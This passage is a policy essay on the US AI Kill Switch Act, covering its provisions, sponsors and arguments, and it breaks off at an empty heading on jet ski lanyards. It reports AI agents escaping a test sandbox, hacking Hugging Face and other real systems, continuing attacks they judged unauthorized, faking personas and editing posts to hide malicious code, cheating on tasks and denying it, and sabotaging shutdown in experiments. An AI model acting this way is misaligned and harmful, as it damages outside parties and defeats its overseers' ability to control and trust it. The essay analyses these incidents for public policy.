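# Ted Lieu's case for the AI Kill Switch Act

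## The bill and its two sponsors

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill before the United States House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI developers to keep a working means of shutting down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain kinds of incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The public case for the bill is that humans must be able to turn off "rogue" AI, the sponsors' word for a system that acts outside what its developer or operator intended, and that people already put kill switches on other powerful machines. The case also includes the events of June 2026, when the federal government improvised with an export law in response to the hacking abilities of two models from the company Anthropic.

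Lieu represents part of Los Angeles County and has been one of his party's main voices on AI for several years. He introduces himself as "a computer science major" in the press release announcing the bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In the last Congress he co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. He now co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, which House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries convened, Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). His two fellow co-chairs are Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026).

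Moran already had an AI bill of his own, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which he introduced on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor. It would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, as Nextgov explained in *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Kill Switch Act also has a reporting duty, so the two bills overlap, although they went to different committees. Moran's emphasis differs a little from Lieu's. Lieu talks about catastrophic harm, while Moran says that AI will keep advancing "and it should", and presents human control as a matter of stewardship that calls for "achievable policy".

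Understanding the bill requires some technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or using websites, rather than only answering questions. Guardrails are measures meant to stop a model from doing or helping with harmful things. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a developer tests a model so that it cannot affect anything outside. Lieu's op-ed of 14 August, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), describes it as a sealed space without internet access.

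In his July statement, Lieu first raises the shift from models that answer questions to agents that take actions. His examples are financial transactions, transportation systems and cyber operations, where a mistake does damage before anyone reads the output.

### Whom the bill covers

Lieu's office posted U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as a draft stamped 13 July 2026, and the provisions described here follow its wording. The official record of the introduced bill, H.R. 9917, also cited as U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has the same long title. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) and the policy tracker PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* summarize the introduced bill, and the figures they give for coverage, deadlines and penalties match the draft. No difference between the two versions has come to light,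 though such summaries would not reveal a small change of wording.

The act would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would give the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that handles computer security. CISA would therefore write the detailed rules, as Roll Call noted in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

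Coverage depends on the size of the AI system and the size of the business. Under the draft, an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. A developer with its own chips may have spent less than that and still exceed the threshold. If cloud prices fell by half, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching it.

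A company is a "covered entity" if it meets all three of the bill's conditions. It must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. And it must have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

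The sponsors speak of developers throughout, but this definition doesn't require the company to have trained the model. A firm with a large enough business built on somebody else's model would seem to qualify. A developer that only publishes its weights and doesn't host the model probably would not. In the revenue condition, "such technology" could mean one model or all of a company's covered models. On the narrower reading, a model in its first year on the market would have no earlier revenue to count.

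Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to reach companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security (the draft lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities), and how developers deploy their models and make the weights available. The last factor could allow a future Secretary to cover models with published weights. Much of the bill's reach would therefore depend on rules that have not yet been written.

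### What a covered company would have to do

On the same 90-day schedule, the Secretary would issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference of a covered model, end users' access to it, and shut it down. The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what that adds to stopping inference and ending everyone's access. Companies would also have to be able to suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risking a covered incident or a breach of the law or the terms of service.

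Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but the list does not include throttling, which means slowing or limiting a model without stopping it, for example by cutting its computing power. Throttling is instead part of a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that the Secretary must consider using as the basis for the rule. The framework matches measures to the severity and immediacy of a risk, from throttling, through disabling a single capability and suspending the model, to shutting it down. The measures also include moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must weigh the chance that any of these steps would disrupt critical infrastructure.

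The bill requires the Secretary to consider the ladder but not to include it in the rule, so a Secretary who studied it and then left it out would still have complied.

The rule would also require a company to report a covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. CISA would have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a covered model. The order is a little odd, because the binding rule is due three months before the guidance on how to comply with it.

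### What counts as a covered incident

Everything after this point in the bill depends on the term "covered incident", which is the draft's name for the events that allow an emergency order. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model, or interference with one;
2. conduct of the model that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
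3. concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a covered model, outside such testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The text lists four examples: acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights. The word "including" introduces these examples, so the list is not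 exhaustive.

The draft defines a covered incident broadly. Deaths and monetary damage matter only for the category of unintended conduct; sabotage, concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no harm. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent deletes the tests that the program was failing. The agent has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend. Homeland Security is unlikely to order a shutdown over that, but companies must report every covered incident within 15 days, and a company that took the definition literally could end up filing many reports. CISA's rules might narrow what companies report in practice, but the draft directs CISA to revise only the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, not the definition of covered incident.

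### The emergency order and what follows it

Under the draft, only the Secretary of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who have no veto. Nextgov reported instead that all three officials would gain the power to issue these orders.

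Under the draft, the emergency power is available only after a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in the release from Lieu's office for empowering the government to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the draft uses the phrase "credible risk" in the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider for the rule. A covered incident doesn't require damage, however. A model that hides a capability from its monitors has caused one even if nobody is hurt.

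The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That action may involve using any of the four required abilities, and the wording seems to allow milder steps such as throttling.

After receiving an order, the company must act as soon as practicable to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the model has been running). It must also notify operators and users, as far as it can, of the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried the order out, both as soon as practicable. Because the weights survive a shutdown, investigators can still examine them and the company could run the model again later. CISA must check the company's confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary must also send Congress a report with the determination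 behind the order, the actions ordered and the company's name, though the draft sets no deadline.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is denied if there is no response, so a model could be off for a week before its owner has an answer. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The draft does not require the company to petition the department first. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one when the danger has passed.

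After notice and a hearing, the Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the act and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company right at the $500 million revenue threshold that violated the emergency provisions for 25 days could owe fines equal to its revenue from the technology in the qualifying year. The Secretary must consider how serious the violation was, the company's record, its good faith and whether it came forward on its own. A trivial or technical violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery.

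CISA could subpoena documents and testimony and investigate abroad where the law allows, and the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. Companies' submissions would stay largely out of public view, because the draft exempts the nonpublic ones from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. Under this draft, it would be mainly the government that learns from the incident reports, which Lieu's office says will let "us" learn from failures.

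### From June to introduction

The bill arrived at the end of a busy six weeks.

- **12 June 2026.** The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* gives the date; the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call.
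- **25 June.** Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act.
- **13 July.** The House drafting system stamped this date on the text that Lieu's office later posted.
- **The week of 13 July.** Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems.
- **21 July.** OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agent had been running on its own models during an internal test.
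- **23 July.** Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

The Hugging Face intrusion can hardly explain most of the bill's wording, although Broadband Breakfast calls it "the breach behind the bill" and most of the July coverage presents it the same way. The draft predates OpenAI's announcement by eight days, and its file also carries a time stamp of 25 June, which suggests that drafting began in June, within two weeks of the Commerce order. The breach may well explain the attention the bill received when it came out.

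### Where the bill stands

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. For almost eight weeks, Moran was its only cosponsor. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, joined on 15 September, and nine more Democrats signed on in October. That brought PRIA's list to twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans.

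Several groups that campaign for AI safety rules backed the sponsors from the start, including the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office's release does not give the wording of the question, and few people would probably tell a pollster that they oppose having an off switch. A 23 October article, which Lieu's office reposted on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, called the kill switch an easy sell on the campaign trail and cited critics who saw such proposals as more political theater than workable policy.

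Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the earlier task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a broader bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace weaker state ones, but Broadband Breakfast reported that he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November he would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond the federal standard. Trahan has since outlined a version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

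He wants the Kill Switch Act to move sooner. In the same interview he said "it can be done in a lame duck session", meaning the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. He ran unopposed, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. By then Lieu's party will control the House, and he will help set its agenda.

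## Rogue AI and the claim that humans must be able to turn it off

The sponsors' main argument fits into one paragraph of Lieu's July statement and a few sentences that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu wrote around it. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions.
2. Powerful systems can "go rogue", act in "extremely dangerous" ways or "resist human intervention".
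3. No law makes developers keep a working means of stopping such a system.
4. The law should therefore require one, and should give the federal government "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model.

The sponsors want companies to have a duty to keep a means of shutdown and the government to have the power to decide when to use it, but their premises support the duty much better than the power. If developers might let their means of shutdown lapse, Congress has a reason to make them keep it. To justify the government's power, the sponsors need a further claim, perhaps that a company may not notice what its model is doing or may be slow to switch off a product that earns it money. Neither sponsor made that claim in July. They based their case for the power on the Commerce Department's June order, which is a separate argument.

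Moran made a different argument in the same release. He described stewardship as ensuring that people can still control the technology they create. On this view, the duty comes from building the technology, so it would apply even to a model that had never misbehaved. Evidence of good behavior therefore couldn't refute his argument, whereas evidence can test Lieu's, which depends on how AI systems behave. Moran's argument is also vaguer. It doesn't specify which models a law should cover or what counts as control, and his statement doesn't mention federal shutdown orders.

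### What "rogue" means

Neither sponsor defined "rogue" in July. The nearest term in the draft bill is "loss-of-control scenario". The meaning that best fits the sponsors' usage is a system acting, with or without malice, outside what its developer or operator intended. But people use the word for at least four situations, which call for different remedies.

A model can act against its instructions. In his August op-ed, Lieu cites an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. When asked why, the agent replied that it had acted on its own and violated all its principles.

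A model can pursue its task by means that nobody wanted. Lieu illustrates this in the same op-ed of 14 August, so the example was not part of the July case. He imagines sending his son out for a gallon of milk with $4 when the price has risen to $5. The boy returns empty-handed, and it would not occur to him to rob a bank for the missing dollar. Lieu argues that an agent fixed on its goal lacks that kind of common sense. It's a good example because no parent tells a child not to rob a bank. The parent relies on limits that the child also takes for granted, but that an agent may not observe.

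When a model with weak guardrails helps a malicious user, the model is following instructions and the problem is the user. In July, Lieu's office distinguished this from going rogue when it wrote of a model that "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) includes a post on X in which Lieu himself combined the two, describing a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

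A model can also resist being stopped, for example by disabling its shutdown mechanism. This is the only situation in which the kill switch itself might fail. The switch would work against an agent that was disobedient, overzealous or controlled by someone with bad intentions, if somebody used it in time.

The press used the word "rogue" just as loosely. ABC News published *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) on the day the bill was introduced, but OpenAI had not used the word in its announcement two days earlier. It had described its models as "hyperfocused" on a test.

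### The intrusion at Hugging Face

That test is the sponsors' leading example. OpenAI was using an exercise called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its released products. The sandbox they ran in had no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its systems to take them.

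When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it identified two of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to sell. In its fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. Lieu's office had named only GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that "went rogue". This directs readers' attention to a product on the market, although most of the damage came from a model that no customer could use.

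The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to several clusters of Hugging Face's servers and collected internal credentials. They also used accounts on four other online services and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

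The attack did little harm to customers. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, according to a Hugging Face summary that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. In its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

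Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without help from OpenAI. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity "internally". This is true but flattering, because according to OpenAI's August timeline, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. On 20 July, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. OpenAI realized that both companies were dealing with the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

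The first premise, that AI now acts as well as answers questions, needs little more support. Lieu gives a more everyday example in his op-ed. About a year earlier, he had an AI agent pitch an article to the *Los Angeles Times*, which published the article. He set up a new email account for the experiment because he couldn't predict what the agent would do with his real one.

The intrusion fits the milk example closely. The agents wanted a correct answer and went to absurd lengths to get it, although many already had it and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score it. There was also some defiance. In written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called an attack "arguably unauthorized" and argued for continuing anyway. Other agents saw what the group was doing and declined to join in. In August, Lieu concluded from the intrusion that advanced models "will stop at nothing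 to complete a task", but those refusals count against so strong a claim.

No malicious user was involved, and neither company reported that an agent resisted when staff halted the runs. The closest thing to resistance came earlier, after OpenAI closed one unauthorized route in the first week of July without understanding its significance. By 8 July, agents in the resumed tests had found other unauthorized routes.

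### Later incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July it published the results as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organization's systems. These six runs made up three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests, gave them access.

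The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's systems in all four of its runs and continued each time. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

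Two more companies then disclosed incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Meta confirmed soon afterwards that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during testing. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said there had been no sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's incident still prompted a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published by the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026), questioning the company's containment and monitoring.

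In August, Lieu cited the Anthropic and Meta cases as evidence that OpenAI was not alone. They show that models from several companies will attack a real system if they mistake it for a target. But Anthropic's three incidents, Meta's one and OpenAI's case at Irregular all trace to a faulty test environment at a single contractor, so they are weaker evidence of a spreading problem than the number of companies suggests.

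The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate case. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorized. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity.

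In the most serious sequence, between 25 and 28 July, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online personas and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it.

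AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no model had escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction, the same assumption that the parent in Lieu's example makes about bank robbery.

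A rate of one run in 12 is therefore weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, as is Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. The set-ups differ too much for the rates to be averaged. AISI also ran a broader set of tests for a milder failing, cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines this as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat. DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* puts the rates at between 8 and 14 percent for five models, and AISI regards its own counts as a lower bound. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they said it was wrong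 less than half the time.

In September, after the summer's first wave of incidents, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case involving OpenAI, which the company called a "misalignment".

This is good evidence that AI systems can go rogue in the sense of pursuing a task by unwanted means. Whether they are "extremely dangerous" is harder to judge. The worst known results are stolen credentials, exposed data and a few frightened security teams, which are far less serious than the catastrophic harm in the title of Lieu's press release. But AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human. With a more capable agent or a less careful maintainer, the outcome could have been worse.

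The remaining part of the premise is that AI systems may "resist human intervention". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) cites research in which some frontier models sabotaged instructions to shut down in controlled tests. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that chatbots have defied and deceived users who wanted another model deleted. The companies' and AISI's accounts of how they halted their tests in July mention no such behavior. So the evidence for the most alarming item on Lieu's list comes from experiments designed to look for it. That evidence is a reason to test shutdown mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any model in public use would defeat one.

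### Rogue models or careless testers?

Many security specialists attributed the Hugging Face incident to human failures. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, collected these views in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) and used them to argue against the bill. She argues that OpenAI described its own negligence as a feat of its technology, and that Congress accepted the description. In her view, a kill switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, but the incident revealed a company that disabled its safeguards, misconfigured its sandbox and exposed an outsider to harm with no oversight and no clear liability. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent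 audits of testing, liability to third parties and security standards for internal tests.

Much of what came out later supports her. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI also had not switched on its system for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that a model does what its developers want.

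But Klonick's phrase "someone left the door open" describes Irregular's test environment better than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws. Accidental access also doesn't explain what a model does with it. Given the same kind of access, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer model stopped. AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded its models for increasingly elaborate cheating.

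Klonick allows that the safety community "can plausibly claim vindication", since an agent did break containment and attack a third party. She wrote on 29 July, before OpenAI had published most of these findings. Outside researchers have only partly checked them. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period leaves out the warning signs of late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access but the people who handled the July response never heard about it.

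The two readings are compatible, and the careless-tester reading weakens the case for the bill less than Klonick supposes. If AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners, as she argues, then their containment will fail again, and some means of stopping a model afterwards is worth having. Her argument is stronger as an objection to the bill's priorities. A kill switch doesn't make up for precautions a company has already skipped, and Congress might feel it had dealt with the problem by passing one. The draft does include incident reporting, which is on her list.

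### No law, and no brakes?

The claim about the law holds up at the federal level. Roll Call reported that Congress had not agreed on a general framework for AI by July, which left the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government assess their most advanced models before wider release, but participation was voluntary. General-purpose statutes work after an incident, if at all. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but even a successful prosecution would not require a company to keep an off switch.

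Lieu went beyond the evidence when he wrote in August that too many AI systems have "a gas pedal and no brake". Anthropic and OpenAI were able to stop what they were running, at least for models on their own computers. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records. OpenAI halted its runs and then deactivated and encrypted the research prototype.

OpenAI's staff were slower to notice that they should stop the agents. Ten days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI, and for the last six of those days the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own networks. In response, the company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe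 cases.

This changes the case for the bill and weakens it a little. A legal duty to keep the ability to shut a model down could still matter later, if competition or customers' dependence on the model made stopping it more costly and companies let that ability decay. But human control also requires someone to monitor the model, which the July argument barely covers. Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that the unauthorized hacks made the bill urgent, in an interview his office reposted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In those cases, the companies needed better monitoring at least as much as a better way to shut the models down.

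### What the 86% poll measured

The sponsors add that the public agrees with them. Lieu's office presented the 86% figure as support for "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the poll. TIME has noted that the institute is a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. The institute is also close to one of the bill's backers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network spoke of "our polling" in the institute's earlier release, *New Polling* (2026).

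The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It asked whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Among respondents, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure (figures are rounded). Agreement ranged from 83% among Republicans to 88% among Democrats, and was lower among voters under 35, at 74%.

The question did not specify any mechanism, as the institute acknowledges, so "this exact kind" is an overstatement. The headline item also wasn't about whether Homeland Security should be able to order a shutdown. The survey closed the day before the Commerce order and six weeks before the bill, so nobody was responding to either, or to Hugging Face.

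The question's format probably pushed the number up. For most of its policy questions, the institute made people choose between a proposal and its strongest objection, but for the off switch it asked only whether they agreed or disagreed. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear nothing against it. Across eight other questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The respondents were also volunteers from online panels rather than a random sample. The stated margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, doesn't cover the ways such volunteers may differ from other voters, although the institute says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of its questions in 2023.

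Even with a generous discount, a large majority would remain. When asked on Fox Business in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, President Trump said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In a University of Maryland survey, 78% supported a more concrete proposal to let the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix the problems it finds. Support was 82% among Republicans and 78% among Democrats.

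## Kill switches on factory machines, jet skis, trains and iPhones

An off switch for AI may poll well partly because people are already used to off switches on other machines. Lieu argued from that familiarity in his op-ed of 14 August, three weeks after the bill. "Kill switches are not exotic," he wrote, and he named manufacturing plants, subways, power grids, jet skis and the iPhone. The release of 23 July compares AI to only one machine, the car, and that comparison comes from two of the bill's supporters, not Lieu or Moran.

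Spelled out, the argument from everyday machines runs:

1. People require, or at least expect, a kill switch on a powerful machine.
2. Frontier AI is a powerful machine.
3. Frontier AI should therefore have a kill switch.

The weak point in the argument is its general claim about machines, because power isn't the reason a machine has a kill switch. A walk-behind lawn mower is not very powerful, yet federal safety rules require its blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. No control stops a whole airliner in flight, though airliners are extremely powerful. Hardly anyone disputes that frontier AI is powerful, but calling it a machine is less exact, since a model can run on thousands of computers at once and stopping it is different from stopping a factory press.

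A kill switch makes sense on a machine that can do serious harm and is safer stopped than running. That version of the argument is sounder, but it no longer settles the question by itself, because someone has to show that stopping the model is safer. It clearly is when an agent is breaking into another company's servers, but when a hospital or utility relies on the model, the answer depends on what alternatives it has.

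Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. For everyday devices, the answers are mostly clear and vary considerably by device.

| Device | Who or what triggers it | Danger it answers | State of the machine afterwards | Who a stop can hurt |
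|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory emergency stop | Any worker within reach | Injury at the machine | Still, until someone resets it | People near a load that only power was holding |
| Jet ski lanyard | The rider's fall | A craft running on with nobody aboard | Afloat, engine off, no steering | A rider who needed the engine to steer clear |
| Train protection | The driver's silence, or equipment on the track or train | Collision or derailment | Stationary, brakes on | Passengers halted in a dangerous place |
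| iPhone lock and erase | The owner, from another device | Theft of the phone and its data | Working, but useless to a thief | An owner who erases data by mistake |
| Order under the draft bill | Homeland Security, through the company | A covered incident | Slowed or offline, weights preserved | Users and anyone who depends on them |

### The factory emergency stop

The red button on a factory machine is the closest thing on Lieu's list to an ordinary kill switch, which a person hits when they see danger. The international standard for these buttons, ISO 13850, calls for a stop that a single human action can trigger. The button is red, normally on a yellow background, and stays in once pressed. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which someone has to do in a separate, deliberate step.

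What happens after the press depends on the machine. The main standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories, and the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same ones:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once, and they coast or a mechanical brake catches them.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on long enough for the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
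- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. Cutting power at once is often safest, but a heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time without power when its motor could have braked it in seconds, and an electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it is lifting.

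This part of the comparison helps the sponsors more than they have noticed. Engineers have long written standards for stopping a machine in an orderly way, so a kill switch need not be the all-or-nothing device critics may imagine. The bill's graduated measures take the same approach. But a factory designer must work out which kind of stop is safe for a particular machine before anyone uses it, while the draft only calls for the Secretary to consider the graduated measures.

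The law also requires emergency stops on fewer machines than the phrase "we build them into manufacturing plants" suggests. The European Union's Machinery Directive requires them on most machines, but exempts hand-held tools and machines on which the device would not lessen the risk. The United States has no federal rule requiring a red stop button on every factory machine. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets rules for particular kinds of machine. A mechanical power press with a clutch and brake must have a red stop control that overrides every other control. A rubber mill, whose rollers can drag in a worker's arm, must have trip bars or cables at the front and back that trigger the stop when the worker's body touches them.

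The European directive also requires that an emergency stop back up other safeguards, not replace them. Factories are supposed to put guards around the blade first. Kate Klonick similarly complained after the Hugging Face incident that a kill switch does nothing about the precautions a company skipped. An AI law modeled on factory safety would have to require those precautions too, but the bill covers only a kill switch and some reporting.

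### The jet ski lanyard

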